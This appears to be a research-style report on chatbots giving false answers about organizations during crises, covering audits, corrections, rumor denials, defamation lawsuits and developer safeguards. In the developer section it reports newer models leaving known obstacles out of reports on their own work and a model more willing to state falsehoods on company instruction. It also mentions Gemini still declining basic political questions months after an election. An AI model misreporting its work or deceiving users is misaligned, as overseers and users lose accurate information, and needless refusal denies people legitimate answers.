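| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten falsehoods in neutral, leading and malicious forms | Repeating the falsehood | 35% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions built on foreign falsehoods | Not rejecting the falsehood | About 25% |
| CivilNet, 2026, neutral questions only | Seven stories about Armenia's election | Producing propaganda | 7% |
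| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | Confirming the falsehood | 5% |

The mix of question styles can change a result several times over. In CivilNet's test on the Armenian election, the average across all three styles is 21%, three times the rate for neutral questions. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mix by arguing that real users include people with an agenda and people who want to produce propaganda. That is fair, but a resident looking for a hospital would ask neutral or leading questions, and a combined figure hides the risk to that resident.

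NewsGuard's method is useful for studying crises because it tests claims in the month they are spreading. The same test would be easier a few weeks later, once reporters had published debunks that chatbots could find. For the same reason, nobody can exactly repeat an audit to check it.

Error rates depend as much on which claims are tested as on how the questions are worded. Fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organizations rated only 8% of claims true, or 11% including claims rated mostly true. A program that called every claim untrue would look right about 89% of the time on such a collection. On the posts that X users ask about, it would be right about half the time, judging by Grok's own verdicts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more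 than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Each model had to pick one of six labels. A model that picked "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" would get the label wrong without misleading anyone much. Full Fact used neutral questions in its trial, but about claims its reporters had already decided to check.

A test can also use the wrong version of a chatbot, as Google complained about Full Fact's trial. Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Researchers like developer interfaces because they can send thousands of questions automatically, but there is no general rule for using the results to estimate what the public sees.

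Some of the most vivid evidence, such as Factnameh's collection of Grok's errors, includes no total. Other studies have a total but count something other than errors. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, finds that leading AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But a chatbot can cite a state news agency to contradict it, and it can invent a ministry's statement without citing anyone. Jordaan (2026) points out in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that measuring accuracy alone can also miss problems, because chatbots can get the facts right and still go wrong on context and judgment.

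Finally, the models keep changing. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT-5.2 the following January. Most of these studies took months to appear, so readers usually learn how a chatbot behaved one or two versions ago. Problems caused by missing information may change more slowly than the models.

### From an error rate to a number of errors

Even a low error rate produces many false answers on a platform as busy as X. The disagreements between Grok and Perplexity imply an average error rate of at least 6.8%. If that rate applied to all 1,671,841 requests that Renault and colleagues counted, the bots would have given about 114,000 wrong verdicts between February and September 2025, or roughly 470 a day.

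The calculation assumes that posts rated by both bots resemble the rest, but the posts rated by both may be more contentious. It also treats every request as serious, although Wack and Warren classified 24% of the queries in their sample as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Excluding that share would leave about 86,000 wrong verdicts. But the count covers only English-language requests on one platform.

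Requests also cluster in a crisis. DFRLab counted about 60,000 Grok posts dealing with misinformation or verification in the first four days of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. At the same 6.8% error rate, about 4,000 of them would have been wrong, or 1,000 a day on one subject. The real number was probably higher, because that rate was measured across eight months of ordinary news, which includes many easy questions.

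*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok, found that its answers often reach few people. But an error with a single reader still matters if that reader is deciding whether to leave the house, and any error can spread widely as a screenshot.

### Counting false claims about organizations

No study cited here reports a separate error rate for claims about organizations. NewsGuard lists "companies and brands" as a topic, but its published summaries don't give a rate for it. The broadcasters' figure for sourcing problems presumably counts answers that credit a newsroom with something it never reported together with other faults. Guo and colleagues counted stock phrases about official confirmation but did not check with each institution.

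Wack and Warren come closest to a count, but they counted questions rather than errors. In 4.6% of the queries Grok answered, the dispute was over whether a quotation was genuine. That is about 1,400 queries in their 10% sample, or roughly 14,000 across X in two months. Those quoted include politicians and celebrities as well as organizations. Many claims about organizations, such as what a ship carried or whether a hospital closed, fall under the 90% of queries that dispute a statement of fact.

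These quotation queries would be an easy place to start. A researcher could select the ones about organizations, search each organization's archive for the quotation, ask its press office about any that weren't there, and compare the results with Grok's verdicts. This would catch cases where Grok confirmed a forged statement, as Gemini did in York. If the sample included genuine statements, it would also catch cases where Grok denied them.

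A test that uses prepared questions would miss the details a chatbot adds unprompted. Copilot, for example, wrongly stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham, though nobody had asked about such a match. To find errors like that, researchers would have to sample chatbot answers and list every statement in them that a named organization said, did, issued or owned something, or was present at an event. Two people would then check each statement independently, because people can disagree even on simple judgments. In Wack and Warren's study, two human coders agreed on only 84% of Grok's replies when they sorted them into four simple categories.

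The checkers would need a category for statements that no record supports or contradicts. They would also need to judge each statement twice, once against what reliable sources had published when the chatbot answered and once against what later proved true. Otherwise they would credit lucky guesses as knowledge and mark a careful "nobody has confirmed this" as a failure. Grok could have earned little credit for such caution in early 2026, since it declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered.

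Studies should report the error rate both per statement and per answer. If each answer contains three statements about organizations and 2% of statements are false, up to 6% of answers contain a false statement. Reporting only the 2% would make the chatbot look safer than it is for users.

Such a study would need only about 1,100 statements to estimate an error rate of roughly 3% to within one point either way. To have a good chance of detecting that the rate is 6% in the first six hours of a crisis and 3% later, it would need about 750 statements from each period, and more if many of them come from the same answers. Grok's replies on X would be the easiest source, because they are public and timestamped. For ChatGPT or Gemini, researchers would have to ask the questions themselves during the event, so they would need the questions, accounts and checkers ready before anyone knows where the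 next crisis will be.

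## What corrections by organizations and fact-checkers achieve

When a chatbot invents a document, the organization that supposedly wrote it has to convince people that the document doesn't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs some of the world's most used research archives, met this problem often enough to publish a warning in December 2025. According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even names of platforms. Two of the invented names are the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*).

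The ICRC adds that a missing record does not mean it is withholding information. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made up the reference. It is sensible to explain this in advance, because a researcher with a precise catalogue number may suspect a cover-up when told that no such file exists. The notice's claim that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists is too strong, since some models do decline questions about obscure names, but archive references are still a weak point.

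Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of these contain invented citations. Falls finds it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to prove that a published work doesn't.

A failed search is stronger evidence against a journal article than against a letter in a half-catalogued collection. Suppose a librarian thinks a reference has a 50% chance of being real. If a database search would find a real journal article 99% of the time, one failed search cuts the chance that the article exists to about 1%. If a search would find a real letter only 60% of the time, the chance that the letter exists is still about 29% after one failed search and about 6% after three. The chatbot produced the reference in seconds, but ruling it out may take staff a day.

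The library plans to ask researchers to vet their references and disclose any that came from AI, and it will probably limit the time it spends checking. Disclosure helps the librarian judge whether a reference is real. If the librarian knows that a chatbot supplied the letter and so puts the chance that it is real at 10%, one fruitless search lowers that chance to about 4%. But a hospital or shipping line that has to deny a statement during a war rarely learns where the claim came from, and it has no list of statements falsely attributed to it to check the claim against.

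### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Fact-checkers can do some of this work, and Full Fact has tested whether their articles change chatbots' answers. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article on it, and asked again once the article was online. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, including the York council answer.

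Those 39 are entries in a list, and some cover several models. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers, counting each model separately. The other six come from the second round of questions. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so neither figure gives an error rate. The table shows what happened to some of the claims.

| Claim | Wrong before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
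|---|---|---|
| Fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three right |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it a victory celebration | Both right |
| AI image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire | Grok called it real | Grok right |
| AI image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok right, both Gemini models still wrong |
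| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok still wrong |
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Still wrong |
| Video of a London march in September 2025 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models dated it to May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok called it real | Still wrong |

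Several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so the articles clearly caused some of the improvement. It is hard to tell how much of it they caused, because the trial had no comparison group of claims that nobody debunked. Random variation probably explains little of the improvement, since Full Fact's separate ten-week test found few clear inconsistencies when staff repeated the same questions daily. Six answers stayed wrong, compared with 60 errors in the first round, but Full Fact does not report every model's second answer, so more than one in ten errors could have persisted.

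A fact-check also corrects only the claim it is about. When asked whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly answered no but added a quotation that Mamdani had never said. After the article appeared, Grok left out the quotation but answered that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. In another case, a Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. It then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, which no reporter had set out to check, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

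Google and OpenAI both objected that developer interfaces do not show what ordinary users see. The Gemini website did debunk the claims when Google retested them, but Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks had presumably been online for some time. The result shows that the website can find a published correction, but not what it would have answered before one existed. Google also complained that the models were out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to its newest generation and gave seven of the 60 wrong answers and two of the six that persisted.

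OpenAI's other, stronger objection was that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos. A model that cannot open a link must rely on the words alone, so a user who uploads the picture might get a better answer. Still, the missing picture does not justify ChatGPT's naming an Israeli outlet and an exact date for a clip of a fire in Glasgow.

Even when a correction works, it reaches only people who ask after it appears. Someone who asked on the first evening has already read the wrong answer, and nothing in the trial suggests that they would find out that the answer had changed.

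### Who should deny a claim, and how soon

Organizations had to answer false stories long before chatbots existed. In Caplan's *How to Combat Gossip*, the psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo recommends responding quickly, because people believe a rumor more each time they hear it, and the first repetition adds the most. He says the denial should address the claim point by point with solid evidence, preferably from a trusted, neutral third party. It should also name the rumor, because a company that announces without explanation that its food is safe makes people wonder why.

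Responding with "no comment" usually does harm. In experiments by DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, it left people more uncertain and more likely to think the organization was hiding something. The exception is an organization that already has a strict policy of never commenting and cites it as the reason. A navy that never discusses ship movements could probably rely on this exception, but a hospital couldn't.

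*Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure* (Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz, 2000) also found that denials reduced belief in a rumor and anxiety more when people saw the speaker as honest. The speaker's knowledge and status had no reliable effect alone, but denials reduced belief most when an honest speaker also had these qualities. In the besieged town, a doctor whom the residents trust may therefore be more convincing than a ministry spokesperson.

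In three laboratory simulations with a rumor about an email virus, Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues found some support for denials with strong arguments and a calming tone (*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*). The wording and the speaker's credibility made a visible difference to participants who thought the subject affected them personally, as nearly everyone in a siege would. An email virus is much less frightening than shelling, however, so the effect may not be the same size in a war.

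A bare denial may even backfire. The University of Queensland's *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, the outline of a research project that began in 2002, describes simple denials as often increasing belief in a rumor. This was the project's premise rather than a result, but people also worried about the risk during the Second World War.

Robert Knapp took many of his wartime rumors from a Boston newspaper column that existed to refute them. More than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada ran such "rumor clinics," according to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II 'Rumor Clinics' Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. The Boston Herald printed each rumor in italics, then the word FACT and a refutation in bold. The corrections reached people in the places where they had heard the rumors. Factories posted the column on bulletin boards, department stores put it in pay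 envelopes, and laundries sent it out with the clean wash, according to the New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II*.

The clinics could also trace a story to its source. Frances Sweeney, a Boston activist, followed a rumor about murders at the Fort Devens army base back through two artists and a union official to a soldier who had only complained that the Indians there had no sense of humor. Someone tracing a chatbot's fabrication will get only as far as the first person who asked, who can show nothing but the chatbot's answer.

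The government's Office of War Information argued in 1943 that the clinics spread the rumors they printed. It instead released large amounts of factual information and rarely mentioned the rumors. It also wanted central control over war information, so it had its own reason to oppose the clinics. Allport and Postman conceded that it was hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced rumors, but thought they had made the public more "rumor conscious."

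The fewer people already know a claim, the more a denial risks spreading it. Suppose 100,000 people read a council's denial. It persuades 60% of those who already believed the claim, but 1% of those who first learn of the claim from the denial end up believing it. If 200 readers already believed the claim and the rest hadn't heard it, the denial corrects 120 people and misleads about 1,000. If 20,000 already believed it, the denial corrects 12,000 and misleads 800. At these invented rates, the denial does more good than harm once about 1,600 readers already believe the claim. An organization can roughly judge how far a viral post has spread, but for an error in private chats it may have only one complaint and no way to know whether ten people or ten thousand got the same answer.

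Chatbots add another reason for a correction to repeat the false claim, because their web searches reuse the user's words. A page that gives only the true facts, following the government's wartime method, might never appear in those searches. A reasonable compromise is for the hospital to quote and deny the claim on its own website, without issuing a press release or messaging all its followers. People who ask about the claim would find the page, and few others would hear the claim from it. No study cited here has tested this, and search engines may take too long to index a small site.

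People also need more than a denial. The Institute for Public Relations' *Effects of online rumors on attribution of crisis responsibility* summarizes research by Nekmat and Kong, who argue that when nobody knows the cause of a crisis, telling people what to do and helping them cope should reduce blame more than denial does. For the hospital, this would mean publishing where ambulances should go.

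On July 29, 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific, Grok wrongly told users that the alerts were canceled. Beaty (2025), in the opinion piece *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, argues that in an emergency "eventually right" is as good as wrong, since half the engagement with a viral post can come within two hours. Beaty wants authorities to announce the end of an alert as deliberately as its start, through channels that people learn to recognize beforehand. If a warning center announced every cancellation on one page that people already knew, they could check there whether a cancellation was real, and the center would not need to predict what a chatbot might invent.

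### Community Notes from people and machines

On X, the Community Note on the fake airport video improved Grok's replies almost at once, but most posts never get a note. *Asking Grok* checked 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about between March and May 2025 against the public record of notes. Users requested a note on 11.2% of the posts, and contributors wrote at least one for 4.9%. Of the 8,018 notes they wrote, raters found 18.8% helpful enough to display. Posts about war were among the most likely to attract a note, but only about 7% did.

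The notes were also slow, as the median times show.

| Event | Median time after the post |
|---|---|
| A user first asks Grok to verify the post | 6.0 hours |
| A user first requests a Community Note | 7.5 hours |
| A contributor first writes a note | 10 hours |
| X first displays a note | 21 hours |

Each median covers only the posts that reached that stage. Grok usually replied within three minutes, and someone had asked Grok before the note appeared on 85.7% of the posts that eventually displayed one. For most of a day, Grok's answer may therefore be the only check a reader finds under the post. But the typical reply had 44 views, while a displayed note appears to everyone who sees the post.

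After accounting for a post's topic, popularity and other features, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about the post and whether X later displayed a note on it. They suggest that platforms could use such requests to identify where people want a correction. Their data come from Grok's first months on X, when many people were just trying it out, and they did not check whether its answers were right.

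X also lets AI programs write the notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one and compared it with human contributors. Their program used a version of Grok to search the web and X for evidence, then a small OpenAI model to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes, and human contributors wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts.

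Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, and the gap was smaller among raters further from the center. Raters also chose "good sources" as a reason for their rating more often with the AI notes. Of the AI notes, 7.7% cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of the human notes, which cited posts on X far more often. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the difference was modest. They gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

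Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalizes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones. The AI notes also drew more complaints that no note was needed, often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

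These results measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was true. Raters marked AI-written and human-written notes as incorrect about equally often. The AI's advantage was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and close to nothing on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker also expect people to do better than AI on fast-moving events and niche topics, so AI notes may have little or no advantage in the first hours of a war.

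Another problem is that Grok gathered the evidence for these notes, so they may share its errors. This risk grows as fewer programs write more of the notes. In May 2026, an Indicator article cited by Li and Bakker reported that eight AI bots were writing half of X's Community Notes.

### What a lawsuit can do

If a chatbot or search engine keeps repeating a falsehood, an organization can sue for defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over search summaries that falsely stated the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The summary cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. One was a press release about lawsuits against other solar companies, which Google's system had apparently attributed to Wolf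 River.

The company lists $388,000 in canceled contracts and puts its lost sales for 2024 at about $25 million. Its own denials did not help much. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false, which fits DiFonzo's advice that a neutral party should issue the denial. Google said it had fixed the problem quickly, but in November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the imaginary lawsuit. As with the Airbus answer, the fix may not have covered every wording of the search.

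Wolf River has a relatively strong case. A public figure in the United States has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, whereas a private company generally has to prove only negligence. It also has customers who believed the claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a suit against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who had received ChatGPT's false answer didn't believe it. Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, offers no protection for text that the company's own AI generates, in the view of Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*

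So far the courts have ruled mostly on procedure. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent Wolf River's case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains. The state court does not appear to have ruled on Google's liability by early December. Two suits by individuals have survived Google's attempts to end them. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit proceed but left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the author James Keene's suit proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene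 alleges the false statements were still appearing late that month.

A court in Munich went further and ordered Google to stop spreading claims that the publisher Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary were known for dubious business practices. Google's summaries had confused them with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a similar answer still appeared on February 10, 2026, after the publishers had sent a formal legal warning. The court rejected the defense that users could check the links for themselves, Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The ruling was not final, and Google announced in June that it would appeal.

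An order like this could help an organization more than damages, but it took months to get in peacetime. Defamation law also covers only statements that harm a reputation. A false report that a hospital has moved its patients may endanger them without making anyone think less of the hospital. Some organizations cannot sue for defamation at all. The House of Lords ruled in 1993 that English local authorities may not, so City of York Council could rely on little more than its own denial and a fact-checker willing to publish it.

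## What model developers can do, and at what cost

An organization can deny a false answer or sue over it only after somebody has read it. Chatbot developers can act earlier, because they choose how to train a model, what it must find before it attributes a statement to an organization, and how it behaves when thousands of people suddenly ask about one hospital. They have already tried many possible measures, though usually for elections or ordinary web searches. Most of the measures also prevent users from getting some correct answers.

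### Training models to leave blanks

Most benchmarks reward guessing, so a first step is to use one that doesn't. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, describes such a test, built by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models answer 6,000 questions from memory, without web search, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and a partial answer or an "I don't know" scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a failed attempt at writing code can still be useful, whereas a model should never make up facts.

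When the AA-Omniscience test came out, most models would have scored higher by declining every question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. For this version, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

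The benchmark's second statistic is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, but it is easily misread as the share of all answers that are false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes this mistake while giving Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of the same total. Out of every 100 questions, the model did not get 46 right, and 88% of those is about 40 wrong answers. Subtracting these from the 54 correct answers gives the published net score of 13, allowing for rounding. The same arithmetic gives the missing figures for other models.

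| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 knows far more than Opus 4.5 did. But on the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, about as often as Opus 4.5 did. The two models took different versions of the test, so the similarity may be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement came from knowing more, and very little from declining to answer when unsure.

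How a model handles questions it cannot answer hardly matters for everyday use, since it now gets most of those questions right, but it matters a great deal in the first hour after an attack. Nobody has yet published the name of the school that took in the hospital's patients, so the model's 79% accuracy does not help someone asking for it. Google's newest models handle such questions best. Artificial Analysis gives both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. Even allowing for the change in questions, the drop suggests that a company can quickly reduce how often its models make up answers.

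A low rate is not enough by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with a rate of 8%, probably because it declines most questions. The test covers settled facts, so it also doesn't show how Gemini 4 would handle a page of fresh rumors.

Even the one-point penalty is mild for a crisis, because it makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. Few people would want to choose a road out of a besieged town on those odds. Making guesses worthwhile only above 90% confidence means deducting nine points per error. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although it might answer differently if it knew the rule. A model that got 60% right with a hallucination rate of 4% would make about 1.6 errors per 100 questions and score 46. This second model would be much better to have in an air raid, but it loses under the current scoring, 58 to 67.

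### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucinations using conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error, and whether it repeated the flagged one. It reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns against reading the results as error rates for ordinary use, since the examples are unusually hard. The comparison may also slightly favor the new model, because the conversations were chosen for errors that older models made.

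Another test in the same document more closely resembles a crisis. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who learns that the search didn't work at least knows to look elsewhere.

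The improvement may not last from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary, which says the models it released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A Chinese-language article, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (极客公园, 2026), reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucinations. Complaints in launch week are weak evidence, but they also suggest a decline.

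Anthropic has reported mixed results. It says Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. The newer model is also more likely to deliberately state something false when a company's instructions ask for it and the harm seems low, which is a concern for anyone relying on a chatbot set up by a ministry or an airline. Anthropic reports that hallucination in the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. However, it has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that users may find a more careful model discouraging.

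Mashable criticized Google for publishing no hallucination data in its Gemini system cards. Google replied that it rigorously measures qualities such as helpfulness and tone and is still working on factuality. That exchange predates Gemini 4, and the most useful public figure for that model is the 4% from Artificial Analysis. Google also has its own factuality benchmark, FACTS, on which Google DeepMind (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with 68.8%. The same model guessed wrong on 88% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, so a model can score high on accuracy and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. The Decoder reports that on the FACTS questions about remembered facts, GPT-5 declined 13.3% and got 55.8% of the total right, or about 64% of those it attempted.

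The best evidence on how much correct information users lose when a model is more cautious comes from 2025, when OpenAI compared two reasoning models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. The older model, o3, made at least one major error in 22.0% of its responses, compared with 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. The average number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. These figures may not be typical. The two models also differ in many ways besides caution, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in errors came from saying less.

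OpenAI opened a public page for hallucination test results in 2025, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes. None of these results covers breaking news or reports claims about organizations separately. A developer could add both measurements to its next system card at little cost, since it already has the questions that users asked during past crises.

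### Attributing statements only with a link

Training changes how readily a model guesses. The product around the model can also check an answer before the user sees it. Web search is the most familiar way to do this, and it works well for settled subjects. When gpt-5-thinking wrote biographies for one standard test, 3.7% of its claims were false without browsing and 1.0% with it. In the first hours of a crisis, the pages a search finds are unreliable, so the answer has to show what kind of page each claim came from.

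A good answer about the besieged hospital would state that, as of 2:20 p.m., neither the hospital nor the health ministry had announced a move. It would add that two residents had posted that the patients were at the girls' school, and link to the page where the hospital publishes its notices. This answer gives a time, separates reports from confirmed information, and attributes no statement to the hospital that it didn't make.

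Checking source dates is the easiest part, since most pages carry a date. It would catch a two-year-old article about an evacuation but miss an old photograph in a new post, because the post is dated later than the event it shows.

The stricter rule lets a chatbot write "the council said" only if it can link to the statement. Software could enforce this by checking each sentence that attributes something to an organization against the retrieved pages, and deleting or rewording the sentence if no page supports it. A link alone proves little. Grok's answer about Manchester City Council came with a genuine lease notice, and its answer about collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv named three real news organizations. A lax version of the rule might also have allowed the York answer, if the software had accepted a post containing the forged image. A version that required the council's own website, or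 a news report quoting the council, would probably have stopped it.

Some tools for checking answers against sources already exist. In 2023 Google added a button to its chatbot that runs a web search on the finished answer and highlights the sentences for which it finds similar or conflicting pages. Since January 2025 Anthropic has offered developers a feature that links claims in an answer to exact passages in the documents they supply. Users have to remember to press Google's button, though, and in a data void, where few reliable pages exist, the similar page it finds may be one that repeats the rumor.

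The check also removes some true statements, and how many depends on how common false ones are. Suppose it removes 90% of false attributions and 5% of true ones. If 3% of attributions are false, it removes 27 false ones and nearly 50 true ones out of every 1,000. If 30% are false, as could happen during a crisis, it removes 270 false ones and 35 true ones. A company might reasonably decide that the check removes too many true statements to use on an ordinary day but is well worth having during a war.

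Some true statements have no link to cite. A hospital whose website is down may announce an evacuation by loudspeaker or on local radio, and a strict rule requiring links would treat that announcement as an invention. The chatbot could still report that residents say they heard it. Every check also takes time and computing power, which matters most for the fast, cheap models that answer many of the questions from free users.

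### Special settings for a crisis

If strict rules help mainly in a crisis, a developer needs to know when one has begun. The usual sign is a surge of questions about a subject that few reliable pages cover. Both conditions are necessary, because a cup final also brings a surge, but thousands of reliable pages cover it.

A surge in questions is fairly easy to detect, even when the organization is small. Suppose people normally ask a chatbot about a village clinic twice an hour, at random times. The chance of 12 or more questions in one hour is then a little over one in a million. A company that set its threshold at 12 and watched 100,000 such organizations would get a false alarm about every seven hours. With a threshold of nine, it would get about 24 an hour. Real questions come in clumps, so a real system would have more false alarms, which the second condition would have to screen out.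 The company would also have to recognize that people asking about "the clinic," its doctor and its street all mean the same place.

Google has built something close to this for its search engine. In June 2021 it began showing a notice above some results, warning that they were changing quickly and that reliable sources might need time to publish. Its systems checked whether a topic was developing fast and whether a range of sources had covered it yet. In 2022 it added a similar notice for searches where it had little confidence in any of the results. The first notice corresponds almost exactly to an information gap and the second to a data void. A chatbot could use the same signals to switch to stricter rules.

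When Google's AI summaries drew ridicule in May 2024, the company announced that it aimed not to show them for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. A rule that depends on classifying searches will miss some of them. A year later, a summary wrongly blamed Airbus for the Air India crash, perhaps because the system had classified the search as a question about history.

Elections supply the fullest precedents for restricting answers:

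| Company | What it did in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | Had Gemini decline many questions about elections and suggest Google Search instead |
| OpenAI | Had ChatGPT send Americans who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, and those who asked for results to the Associated Press and Reuters |
| X and xAI | Had Grok point users to Vote.gov before answering questions about the US election |

The change to Grok followed a mistake that resembles a crisis confabulation. When President Biden left the presidential race on July 21, 2024, people wanted to know whether another candidate could still get on the ballot, and Grok falsely told users that the deadline had passed in nine states. Screenshots spread to other platforms, and Grok kept repeating the claim for ten days. Five secretaries of state, who run elections in their states, then wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, and urged X to send Grok's users to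 CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. X chose Vote.gov instead. The officials could press for a change because they knew the law, had the standing to complain and weren't under attack.

OpenAI counted about a million answers that pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the vote, and about two million that pointed to the news agencies on election day and the day after. The counts do not measure how many people followed those pointers.

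A broad restriction can outlast its purpose, as Google's did. In March 2025, four months after the election, the news site TechCrunch found Gemini still declining some basic political questions. A crisis setting should have an end date, or a rule that lifts it once enough reliable pages exist.

Directing users to official sources is harder in a war than in an election. Companies knew the date of the vote years ahead and could agree on which website was official. In a war, the official source may belong to one of the fighting sides, and a chatbot that sends everyone to a ministry is taking a side. For practical matters, the safer choice is usually whoever runs the service, such as the hospital, the water company or the Red Cross. For disputed matters, such as who struck a school, the chatbot can attribute each claim to the government that made it. Someone still has to compile the list of sources,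 in many languages, before the fighting starts.

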